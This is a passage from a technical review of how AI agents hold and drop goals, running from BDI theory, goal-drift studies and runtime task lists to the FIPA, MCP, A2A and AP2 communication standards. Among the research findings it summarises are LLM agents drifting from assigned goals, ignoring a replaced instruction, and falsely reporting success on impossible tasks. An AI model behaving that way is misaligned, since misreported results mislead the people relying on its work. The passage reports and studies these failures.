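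The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation was that the world changes more during slow planning, so the agent needs to reconsider sooner. This is compatible with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that slow planning favours boldness, because the cautious agent replanned after every step, much more often than the adaptive agent chose to.

Their agent knew how often holes appeared and disappeared, and those rates never changed. Such knowledge is rare outside a simulation, and the builder of an LLM agent seldom has it. But the builder can still use the experiments to think about whether an agent should keep or drop a goal, by considering how fast the situation changes, how much time and computation it takes to reconsider, and how much the agent loses by missing something.

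### LLM agents that drift from their goal

As an LLM agent runs, the text that states its goal becomes a smaller part of the prompt. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent gradually ceasing to pursue its goal. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the agent gives up the goal without believing that the goal has been achieved or is impossible.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure how far agents drift from their assigned goals. The agent has standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push it towards another, such as reducing emissions. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents tested drifted to some degree, partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the run.

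Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Their drift score runs from 0, when all the agent's money is in stocks that serve its goal, to 1, when all of it is in stocks that serve the rival goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at almost exactly 0.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the original goal. This matters in practice because agents often continue work that another agent started. The effect of an inherited history varied considerably in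 a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room.

Some models made the opposite mistake and kept a goal too long. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude generally switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. The same model could therefore resist pressure to abandon a goal and still fail to drop one that its instructions had replaced. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may well do better.

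### Settling on a plan too early

An agent can also keep the right goal but commit too soon to one way of achieving it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to research with a search tool. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its processing. The more similar these states were across a question's ten runs, the less the runs tended to vary in length (a correlation of −0.35).

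Settling early was a poor indicator of whether the model was right. It got 23 questions wrong in all ten runs. On questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, its hidden states were about as similar as on questions it usually answered correctly. Much of the correlation arose because the runs had found the same documents. When Mehta and Datta told the model to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. They concluded that their measure detects stability and can't show by itself that a commitment was premature.

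*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Tileworld. In one test world, an agent has to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and replans only when a move fails. A "conservative" agent relies only on what it has seen and plans as far as the next unexplored room. In the other test world, the agent has to move an object from one room of a household to another. The team tested DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on both tasks, and Gemini-3-Flash only on the coin task.

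Both kinds of agent solved similar numbers of problems. The conservative agents usually made fewer failed moves, while the aggressive agents called the model less often. In the coin task, aggressive agents given accurate statistics about the layout, such as how often one room lay west of another, needed around 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents. Without the statistics, they made only slightly fewer calls and failed far more often. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reduction reflects better information as well as greater commitment.

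The models also treated the statistics almost as facts, which would be risky if the figures were wrong. Agents that wrote their own plans did well with a mixed strategy of starting aggressively and turning conservative after a certain number of failures. This is a simple version of Schut and Wooldridge's idea of adjusting commitment during the run. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning when the agent has reliable knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, and conservative planning when mistakes have serious consequences.

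Unlike Tileworld's holes, the rooms in these tests stay where they are while the agent thinks. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B in a search puzzle and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, which also don't change while the agent thinks. The model wrote a new plan at every step, at various longer intervals or never. An intermediate frequency worked best in both environments.

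Paglieri and colleagues explain this with a rule much like Schut and Wooldridge's, in which an agent should replan only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of replanning. The games pause while the agent plans, so slow planning cannot make it miss anything. Frequent replanning does harm partly because it makes the agent switch back and forth between subgoals. Too much reconsideration can therefore hurt an LLM agent even when nothing around it is changing.

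### Carrying on when it no longer pays

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested persistence with a fishing game. A net can hold crab, octopus or fish, but only one kind at a time. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers some quantity of each animal and the player chooses one. Choosing the animal already in the net adds to the catch, while choosing another empties the net and starts a new catch. A full net earns a point. The offers change over time and sometimes jump, so abandoning a half-full net can be the better choice.

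The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and higher scores mean too much persistence. They ran each model 40 times.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched so rarely that the researchers could not calculate a score for it. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of the 40 runs, and once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, made the opposite mistake of switching too readily, which gave it a score of −1.68. It filled only 20 nets.

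*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no such stubbornness when it tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Mentioning an earlier investment made no difference under any condition, although it shifts people's choices by about 35 percentage points. The prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, whereas in the fishing game the model had to work that out from the offers. The two results would be consistent if models persist mainly because they fail to notice that a goal is no longer worth pursuing, rather than because of past effort, but no one has tested this explanation directly.

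Whether a model sticks with a failing choice can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic business exercise in which an executive invests in one of two divisions, sees the results and then divides another $20 million between them. Acting alone, the model gave its original choice an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. When two copies of the model had to decide jointly as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the figure fell to 46.2%.

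In a further test, the model played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, owned stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This prompt encourages the model to play a stubborn character, so the figure is a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would behave. The result for two equals is more relevant to systems in which agents deliberate together.

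Agents can also fail to recognize that a goal is impossible. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asks for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, decades before YouTube existed. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sorts the videos by date and scrolls endlessly. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) documents a different failure, in which agents that have seen clear signs that a task is impossible invent missing buttons, fill in the wrong fields, or stop after falsely reporting success.

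### How a runtime holds a goal in place

Builders have added several mechanisms to the runtime to keep an agent working on its goal. The simplest is a task list. The runtime stores the model's to-do list and returns it to the prompt on later passes, so the model can still see the plan during a long run. Each entry typically has a description and a status, such as "pending", "in progress" or "completed". The list helps prevent drift, but it doesn't usually record why each step matters. The model generally decides when to mark a step complete, so it can drop an unfinished step because it mistakenly believes the step is done.

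A progress file does a similar job across sessions. When a project is too long for one context window, the agent saves notes on what it has done, what it has decided and what comes next, and a new session begins by reading them. The notes can include the reason for a goal and when to drop it, but often nothing requires the agent to write these down, and they have an effect only if the next session takes them into account. The new session may also inherit any drift in the notes, much as the models in Menon and colleagues' experiment inherited it from a transcript.

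To guard against false reports of success, the runtime runs a set of tests or has a second model compare the result with the request before accepting the agent's answer. If the check fails, the agent goes back to work. This gives the goal an explicit release condition, but usually only for success, so the agent has no legitimate way to finish if no solution can pass the check.

Limits on steps, time or cost eventually stop such an agent. But these limits don't measure progress toward the goal, so they will interrupt an agent that is one step from success just as they will one that is scrolling forever. A limit also ends the run without settling whether the goal is still worth pursuing, so a person or another program has to decide whether to start again.

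Fan and Lan argue that a task field counts as a BDI commitment only if the runtime records why the commitment is still active and what event would allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. They found prototypes with parts of this, but none with a complete version that builders could use in different systems.

Some recent designs do make reconsideration explicit. The agent in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) calculates how stale its plan is by combining elapsed time, its own movement, and changes in nearby objects and hazards. It replans when the total passes a threshold, much as Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered when something relevant changed.

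In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) applies the idea to a chat assistant that can schedule messages. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the assistant plans to wish them luck in the morning. If the user later says the interview is off, a simple timer would still send the message. In Yang's design, the model has to reconsider each planned message against the latest context before the runtime will send it. This cautious strategy makes sense here because checking one message takes little computation and sending the wrong one is embarrassing.

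Assistants that work for days must also keep track of unfinished work, permitted next steps and deadlines, which the benchmark *OptionWorld* (2026) requires them to do. In one of its cases, an insurer reports an unpaid premium even though the bank had issued a receipt. The assistant has to connect the two records, contact both parties once it has permission, and complete the user-approved action before the deadline.

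Cohen and Levesque's definition suggests what a fuller record of a goal might contain. For a coding agent, it could look like this:

```
goal:         move the payments table to the new database
because:      the old database shuts down on Friday
achieved if:  every payment test passes on the new database
impossible if: the export tool cannot read the table
```

The runtime can test the third line by itself. The fourth may need judgement, since a failed export could mean that the table is unreadable or just that the agent used the wrong settings. The second line is the escape clause. If someone postpones the shutdown, the agent should check whether the move is still urgent. The news will probably come in a message or a document, so the model has to recognise that it affects this goal. Asking the model about this after every step would be slow and might disrupt a good plan. The runtime could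 instead ask only when a new message arrives or an export fails.

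## From FIPA messages to social commitments, and to MCP and A2A

Agents often depend on each other's messages for news that affects their goals or for help with part of a job. Agents written by different people need some agreement on how to interpret those messages. In the 1990s, researchers wrote formal standards for this, then argued over whether a message's meaning lies in the sender's beliefs or in the commitments the sender makes by sending it. Since 2024, companies have written new standards for LLM agents that specify how to send and format messages but mostly leave the models to interpret them.

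### A common language for agents

Early agent projects each invented their own messages. Two teams that wanted their agents to cooperate had to write a translator, and ten independent designs make 45 pairs to translate between. Around 1990, researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, began work on a shared language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). In KQML, agent A tells agent B that it is raining like this:

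```
(tell :sender A :receiver B :content "raining")
```

The first word, called the performative, gives the type of message. Other performatives are used to ask a question, subscribe to updates or look for an agent with a particular skill. The idea came from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. According to *Social Aspects*, a short review of communication in agent theories, the theory's main principle is that an utterance is an action. A speaker performs it to change something, usually the listener's state of mind, and it can fail like any other action.

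KQML's designers described its performatives only informally, and teams adapted them to their own needs. The language split into dialects, so agents from different makers still couldn't talk to each other. The standards body FIPA tried to prevent this by defining each performative in formal logic. It based the definitions on Arcol, a France Télécom language that *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* had proposed for standardisation.

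### A FIPA message, field by field

In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) defined thirteen fields for a message in its agent communication language (ACL). Here is a message from a buyer's agent asking for offers of fifty boxes of plums at a price below 10. It extends an example from the standard with fields for managing the conversation:

```
(cfp
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name buyer)
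  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name seller))
  :content         "((action (agent-identifier :name seller)
                       (sell plum 50))
                     (any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10))))"
  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        fruit-market
  :protocol        fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id buyer-0017
  :reply-with      plums-1
  :reply-by        20021204T120000000Z)
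```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| performative | The type of message, here `cfp`, a call for proposals |
| sender | The agent sending it |
| receiver | One or more agents it is meant for |
| reply-to | Another agent that should get the replies |
| content | What the message is about |
| language | The formal language of the content |
| encoding | How the content is encoded |
| ontology | The vocabulary that defines the content's terms |
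| protocol | The pattern the conversation follows |
| conversation-id | A unique label for the whole conversation |
| reply-with | A label for the reply to quote |
| in-reply-to | The label of the message this one answers |
| reply-by | The latest time for a reply |

The performative is the only required field in a FIPA message. An agent can leave out other fields if the receiver could work them out from context, but FIPA did not specify how the receiver should do this, and did not guarantee that agents relying on context would understand each other.

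The content language lets the seller's agent parse the expression, but it doesn't define `price`, which could be per box or for the whole order, in dollars or in euros. The ontology field names a formal vocabulary that specifies such things, and both agents' developers have to adopt the same one. Somebody has to write that vocabulary, keep it up to date and persuade other companies to use it, for every trade in which agents from different makers are supposed to deal with each other.

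### The formal meaning of "inform"

A second document, the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 types of message. In it, FIPA (2002) gave `inform` this definition:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i( Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ )
   RE:  B_j φ
```

Agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true. FP stands for feasibility preconditions, which must hold before *i* sends the message. B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uif_j φ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe φ and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it.

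RE stands for rational effect, which is what the message is meant to bring about, here that *j* comes to believe φ. The sender can't count on this effect, because the receiver may not trust the sender enough to accept the statement. The receiver is only entitled to conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too.

If *i* wants to report rain and thinks *j* is unsure, it should send `confirm` instead. If it thinks *j* wrongly believes it is raining, it should send `disconfirm`. FIPA built the rest of its messages from four primitives: `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm` and `request`. For example, `accept-proposal`, which a buyer sends to accept an offer, is an `inform` whose content is that the buyer intends the seller to carry out the action. An agent sends `cancel` to tell the other agent that it no longer has such an intention.

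### Patterns for whole conversations

To work out each reply from these definitions, an agent would have to reason about other agents' beliefs. FIPA called using the language this way "an extremely ambitious undertaking" and recommended interaction protocols, which are fixed patterns of messages.

The plum buyer uses the best-known of these, the Contract Net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith devised around 1980 to distribute tasks among computers. The buyer sends its call for proposals to several sellers. Each seller either refuses or proposes a price. After the deadline, the buyer accepts one proposal and rejects the others. The winning seller then does the job and reports the result or a failure. No central program has to track which sellers have spare plums, because each seller checks its own stock when it bids.

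In the simpler *Request Interaction Protocol* (FIPA, 2002), one agent asks another to do something. The second agent refuses or agrees, and if it agrees, it must eventually report success or failure. The first agent can cancel partway through. At any point, either agent can reply that it did not understand, which may end the conversation and make any commitments in it "null and void". FIPA didn't define what a commitment was, so developers had to decide what such a reply would undo.

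An outsider can check whether agents are following a protocol by looking at their messages. Checking whether they follow the definitions of individual messages is harder, and much of the software didn't do it. JADE, a widely used platform for FIPA agents, carried messages without explicitly dealing with their formal meaning, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, which describes an extension meant to handle that meaning.

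### Singh's objection to private beliefs

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued that FIPA was wrong to define the meaning of messages by agents' internal states. A standard is useful only if people can test whether a program complies with it. If an agent named Avi informs another agent, Bob, that it is raining, Avi complies with FIPA's standard only if it believes what it said. But Bob's owner can't look inside Avi to check. Even someone with Avi's source code may not be able to tell, because most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical belief lists may use them differently.

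Singh also complained that FIPA's rules didn't suit commerce. They required senders to be sincere, which nobody can take for granted in a negotiation. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but left such cases outside the specification. The rules could also rule out ordinary remarks. Suppose Avi and Bob have agreed on a price, and Avi wants to close the deal by repeating, "So the price is $5." Avi may not send this as an `inform`, because Avi thinks Bob already believes it.

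The testing objection holds when the definitions are used as a standard between agents built by strangers. FIPA nearly conceded this when it wrote that it had not solved the problem of showing that an agent conformed to the formal model. It also allowed an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the structure of an ordinary program, which makes it even harder to find a belief to check.

The definitions can still be useful to a team that builds its own BDI agents, because the team can see the agents' beliefs and test that an agent never sends an `inform` without a matching belief. Singh accepted that designers could use beliefs and intentions to get an agent to behave properly, but he argued that outsiders need another test. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of insincerity, for example if an agent announces that a road is closed and then sends its own truck down it. Such evidence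 is rarely conclusive, since the agent may have revised its belief or made a mistake.

LLM agents strengthen Singh's case. They have no list of beliefs to inspect, and a company dealing with another company's agent usually can't examine the model behind it.

### Obligations that both sides can inspect

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, proposed to base the meaning of messages on social concepts, since nobody could determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built in different ways. At an auction, a bidder who wins owes the money whether or not they meant to pay. In the same way, an agent that sends a certain message takes on a social commitment, whatever is going on inside it. The usual notation is

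C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition becomes true. For example, C(seller, buyer, payment, plums) means that the seller owes the buyer plums if the buyer pays.

While the condition is false, the commitment is conditional and the debtor doesn't owe the result yet. When the condition comes true, the commitment is detached, meaning the debtor now owes the result. Bringing about the result discharges the commitment. If the condition has a deadline and doesn't come true in time, the commitment expires. If the debtor backs out or misses its own deadline after the condition has come true, it violates the commitment, and the system may impose a penalty.

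The creditor can release the debtor, which is what Alfred refused to do for the welding robot Calvin in Shoham's story. The creditor can assign the commitment to somebody else, as when a shop sells a customer's debt to a bank. The debtor can delegate it to another agent, as when a courier firm hands a parcel to a subcontractor. None of this involves anyone's private state, so anybody who can see the messages and the relevant events can work out which commitments are open.

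Social commitments solve the problem of private beliefs only to the extent that the designer can express conditions and results as things both sides can observe. Both sides can check whether a payment arrived, but they may disagree about whether the plums were ripe. A commitment to deliver "good-quality fruit" is therefore hard to check unless the parties name an inspector or define quality in measurable terms.

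### A NetBill purchase

In *Commitment Machines* (2002), Pınar Yolum and Singh showed what this makes possible, using the example of NetBill, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed for selling digital goods online. In a simplified version, the customer asks for a price, the merchant quotes one, the customer accepts, the merchant sends the goods, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt.

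A conventional protocol lists these six messages in order. A commitment machine instead defines how each message changes what the parties owe:

- A quote creates C(merchant, customer, promise to pay, goods) and C(merchant, customer, payment, receipt).
- An acceptance creates C(customer, merchant, goods, payment), which is the promise to pay.
- Sending the goods makes "goods" true and creates C(merchant, customer, payment, receipt), if it doesn't already exist.
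- Paying makes "payment" true, and sending a receipt makes "receipt" true.

In the usual order, a purchase goes like this:

| Message | What someone owes outright afterwards |
|---|---|
| Request | Nothing |
| Quote | Nothing, because both of the merchant's commitments are conditional |
| Acceptance | The merchant owes the goods |
| Goods | The customer owes payment |
| Payment | The merchant owes a receipt |
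| Receipt | Nothing |

The same definitions allow other sequences of messages. The merchant can begin with an unrequested quote, which works as an advertisement. A customer who already knows the price can accept before getting a quote. This creates a conditional promise to pay, and the merchant may send the goods or ignore the offer.

The merchant can even send the goods first, as a software company does with a free trial. The customer owes nothing yet. If the customer then accepts, the condition of its promise is already met, so it owes payment at once. It can also pay without accepting first, and the merchant then owes a receipt.

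A fixed sequence forbids all of these. If goods arrive when the customer's program is waiting for a quote, the program has to treat the delivery as an error, even though neither side has done anything wrong. A commitment machine also doesn't require the agents to finish the sequence. They may stop whenever neither owes anything outright, so a customer who dislikes a quote can leave.

A designer could write out every permitted order of steps in a conventional protocol, but the result gets large. Winikoff's graph of a six-step purchase with some constraints on the order has sixteen states. With commitments, the designer writes a few definitions, and software can derive the permitted orders from them.

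This flexibility has risks. A merchant who sends goods before the customer accepts may never be paid. The original NetBill reduced this risk by sending the goods in encrypted form and supplying the key only after payment. The commitments record who owes what, but the designer still has to decide which sequences of steps are safe enough to allow.

### Protocols based on information

Commitments also leave a practical problem. Two agents on different computers see messages at different times, so the customer might decline an offer just as the merchant ships the goods. Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), from 2011, deals with this by specifying what information an agent needs in order to send each message. A small purchase could look like this:

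```
Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out id key, out item, out price, out decision

  Buyer  -> Seller: request[out id key, out item]
  Seller -> Buyer:  quote[in id key, in item, out price]
  Buyer  -> Seller: accept[in id key, in item, in price, out decision]
  Buyer  -> Seller: decline[in id key, in item, in price, out decision]
}
```

A sender must already know any value marked `in`, and it supplies any value marked `out` by sending the message. Each purchase has an `id`, and each value can be set only once per purchase. The seller can't quote before it receives a request, because it doesn't know the item until then. The buyer can't both accept and decline, because both messages set `decision`. Each agent can check these rules against its own record of messages, without a central coordinator or a guarantee that messages arrive in order. A designer can add commitments on top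 of BSPL, which does not itself define what the parties owe.

By 2018 Singh was recommending that designers drop the fixed list of message types. In his *Service-Oriented Computing* course slides, he argued that one standard meaning rarely suits every application, so developers add further meanings without documenting them (Singh, 2018). He advised designers to define messages for each application and base their meaning on commitments.

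### MCP connects agents to tools

The new standards for LLM agents started from a more immediate problem. A developer who wanted a model to use a calendar, a database and a code repository had to write an adapter for each. Connecting each of 10 agent applications to 50 tools this way can take 500 adapters. With a shared protocol, it takes 60 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

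Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, data and ready-made prompts, and describes each tool and the inputs it accepts. The agent's runtime contains an MCP client, which fetches the descriptions and passes the model's calls to the server. Messages are in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and follow an existing standard for calling functions on another computer. The server can run on the same machine as the client or be reached over the web.

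An MCP tool is closer to an object than to an agent, since it normally runs whenever a permitted client calls it. Its description doesn't establish that a particular call is authorised or wise. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that community-built servers vary in quality and that permission systems are inconsistent, so companies still rely on isolation, auditing and approval steps in the software around the model.

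### A2A connects agents to each other

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for handing work from one agent to another. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file at a standard web address that gives its name, skills, contact point and login requirements. Another agent, the client, reads the card and sends the A2A agent a message, which can start a task with its own identifier. The client can check on the task's progress, receive updates as they happen, or cancel it. When the task is finished, the client receives the results, called artifacts.

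The agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts. Xiong and colleagues point out that this suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but makes it harder to debug a failure, verify the work or decide who is liable. Singh's argument also began with agents that have to interact without seeing each other's internal workings.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. Xiong and colleagues describe the new foundation as the centre of current agent standards, created to stop the field from splitting into incompatible products. A2A has also absorbed earlier designs, such as the Agent Communication Protocol. Neutral governance gives competitors a way to agree on new versions and tests, but FIPA was also neutral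 and never solved conformance testing for its message definitions.

A2A's agent cards do part of the job of FIPA's directory. On a FIPA platform, agents registered their services with a program called the directory facilitator. An agent could ask it which agents offered video on demand, for example, and get back a list. An agent card describes only one agent, so the client has to know where to find the card or use a separate registry.

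A2A's task states are a close match for FIPA's Request protocol:

| FIPA Request protocol | A2A task |
|---|---|
| `refuse` | Rejected |
| `agree` | Working |
| `inform`, with the result | Completed, with artifacts |
| `failure` | Failed |
| `cancel` | Cancelled |
| No state for missing details | Input required |

The last row shows an improvement. A FIPA agent that received an incomplete request could reply that it had not understood, or start another conversation to ask a question. An A2A agent can pause the task, ask for what it needs and carry on. `agree` and "working" correspond more loosely. An agent that sends `agree` says it intends to do the job, possibly later and under a stated condition, while "working" means only that the job is under way. Neither creates a record that the agent owes the result.

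### Shared meaning is the weak layer

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) scores 18 protocols for LLM agents on nine features, three for each of three layers. Transport, streaming and security belong to the communication layer. Message formats, the stages of a task and error handling make up the syntactic layer. The semantic layer covers asking for clarification, keeping a shared context and checking that a result matches what the sender meant.

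Most protocols scored well on the first two layers and poorly on the third. MCP received full marks for transport, streaming, message formats and errors, partial marks for security and task stages, and no marks for the semantic features. A2A received full marks for everything except verification, where it received partial marks.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a request to book a flight to Springfield. Even if the message arrives intact and in the required format, the agent may book a flight to Illinois for someone who wanted Massachusetts. When a protocol doesn't cover such cases, developers handle them in prompts and custom code. Systems are then harder to connect, because the extra rules aren't in the protocol. Singh had made the same complaint about FIPA's fixed message types.

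The scores are the survey team's judgements, based mainly on specifications and stated design goals rather than tests of running systems. Some are debatable. For example, MCP received no credit for clarification, although a version from June 2025 added a way for a server to ask the user for missing information. A2A's full mark for clarification shows that an agent has a way to ask which Springfield the user meant, but the model still has to detect the ambiguity.

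A few of the smaller protocols are designed to specify more of what messages mean. With Agora, agents first discuss an unfamiliar task in ordinary language. They then record the agreed fields, units and conditions in a document identified by a hash of its text. In effect, the agents write a small shared ontology when they need one. If the task becomes common, an agent can have its model write a program to handle it, so later exchanges don't need the model. The Predict and Explain Protocol requires each reply to carry one of a few labels, such as RATIFY, REFUTE or REVISE, which are in effect performatives that state how the reply relates to the other side's prediction and explanation.

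### What language models changed

Language models removed much of the need for a shared ontology. The plum buyer's agent could now write, "I need fifty boxes of plums for under $10 a box. Can you supply them?" A seller's agent would understand, even if its database listed them as "Prunus domestica, 5 kg crate", and could ask if the price were ambiguous. FIPA's designers had to get every company to agree on vocabulary beforehand, which was a serious obstacle to connecting agents from different makers.

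Agents that exchange ordinary language lose a guarantee about how the other side will interpret a message. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives an example in which someone wants to avoid a visitor to their university and has their assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor arrives. The host's assistant should answer only if it already knows. If it asks the visitor and explains who wants to know, the result is embarrassing. Dignum and Dignum argue that traditional agents can use different types of request for asking what another agent knows and asking it to find out, whereas agents using ordinary language can misunderstand which is meant.

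FIPA's standard question, `query-ref`, might not have prevented the embarrassment by itself. Under FIPA's rules, an agent that decides to answer but lacks the information forms an intention to get it, which could include asking the visitor. The developers would have needed a special message type for "answer only from what you already know". Today, the assistant can write that instruction in a sentence, and a good model will usually follow it, but without the guarantee that a special message type would give. That guarantee matters more when a mistake costs money.

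Language models also don't record obligations by themselves. Suppose the seller's agent replies, "Sure, we can get you fifty boxes by Friday." This could be an estimate, an offer or a promise. A FIPA agent would have had to choose between `inform`, `propose` and `agree`, so the message would at least have carried a label. Two language models may interpret the sentence differently without either flagging it as ambiguous. The buyer's agent might then cancel its other supplier while the seller's agent sells the plums to someone else.

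Even if both agents understand the sentence the same way on Monday, it may have dropped out of their context windows by Thursday. A task marked "working" in A2A shows that the seller's agent is doing something, but not whether the buyer has to pay if the plums arrive on Saturday.

A runtime could fill this gap without going back to FIPA's logic. The language model would draft the commitment from the conversation, for example as C(seller, buyer, $450 paid by Thursday, fifty boxes delivered by Friday). Language models are well suited to this because they can turn loose talk into a precise record and ask about whatever is missing. Both sides would have to confirm the draft, because otherwise each would only have a record of its own interpretation. Each runtime would then store the commitment and watch for the payment and the delivery.

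### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Builders have gone furthest in this direction with payments. If an agent buys something by mistake, the customer, the merchant and the bank all need to know what the customer authorised. A record of the agent's reasoning would not help much, because it belongs to one party and may not reflect why the agent acted.

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed digital documents called mandates. A digital signature shows who approved a document and reveals any later change to it. In the original design, a customer who is present during the purchase reviews the final basket and signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price. The merchant also signs the basket to confirm that it will fulfil the order. A customer who won't be present signs an intent mandate in advance, such as permission to buy two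 concert tickets for up to $200 when they go on sale. A third mandate, the payment mandate, shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

The signed cart closely resembles a pair of commitments. The merchant owes the listed goods if the customer pays, and the customer has agreed to pay the listed price. The cart also meets Singh's main requirement, because a bank can check the signatures without knowing what either agent believed.

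An intent mandate, by contrast, gives the agent permission to buy within certain limits, but doesn't oblige it to buy anything or promise the merchant a sale. It may also describe the desired purchase in ordinary language. If the customer signs a mandate for "good seats near the stage", the signature proves that they approved those words but not that row 30 counts, so part of the judgement the mandate was supposed to settle is still open.

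Mandates also cover only part of a commitment's life, since they are evidence only of what people authorised up to the moment of payment. If the tickets never arrive, the parties fall back on the merchant's terms and the card network's dispute rules. Coral, one of the protocols that Yuan and colleagues surveyed, covers more of what follows by holding the payment in escrow until the record shows that the agent has met the agreed criteria. This works for results a computer can verify, such as a file that passes a set of tests, but someone still has to report that a crate of plums arrived and that the fruit was edible.

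Most promises between agents involve no payment. A research agent may tell a writing agent that it will check three figures before noon, and the writing agent may schedule its work around that. No bank stands to lose money if the research agent fails to check them, so there is less pressure to build a signed record. The writing agent still needs to know whether it can rely on the promise, and whom to ask if the figures haven't arrived by noon.

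## Gaia, Prometheus and the design of systems with many agents

Before a research agent and a writing agent can work together, somebody has to decide that the system needs both and what each is responsible for. Methodologies such as Gaia and Prometheus helped designers make these decisions, while languages such as AgentSpeak(L) only gave programmers a way to write each agent. Builders of LLM agents started out without these methodologies, and since 2025 researchers have measured how the resulting multi-agent systems fail and when extra agents are worth having.

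### What a methodology added to programming

A methodology sets out an order of steps, the document each step should produce, and ways to check the documents against each other. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny presented an early version of Gaia in 1999 in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*. They thought existing object-oriented methods had no good way to describe an agent's independent problem-solving or the organisation it belonged to, so they asked the designer to think like someone setting up a company.

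In Gaia, the designer first identifies the roles in a system and only later decides which agents will fill them. These roles are like those in a company, such as president or salesperson, which exist regardless of who fills them. One person in a small firm may fill several roles, such as making the tea and fetching the mail, while a large firm has many salespeople.

Gaia has two stages. During analysis, the designer lists the roles, works out how they interact, and then goes back to describe each role in full. During design, the designer groups roles into types of agent, specifies what each agent does, and maps which agents communicate. Gaia leaves the inside of each agent to ordinary programming techniques. Wooldridge and colleagues meant it for systems of fewer than 100 fairly large agents, all serving one overall goal.

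### Gaia's coffee filler

Their running example is a role that keeps an office coffee pot full. Lightly tidied, its description looks like this:

```
ROLE         CoffeeFiller
Description  Keep the pot full and tell the workers
             when there is fresh coffee
Protocols    Fill, InformWorkers
Activities   CheckStock, AwaitEmpty
Permissions  reads    coffeeMaker    (which machine)
                      coffeeStatus   (full or empty)
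             changes  coffeeStock    (how much is left)
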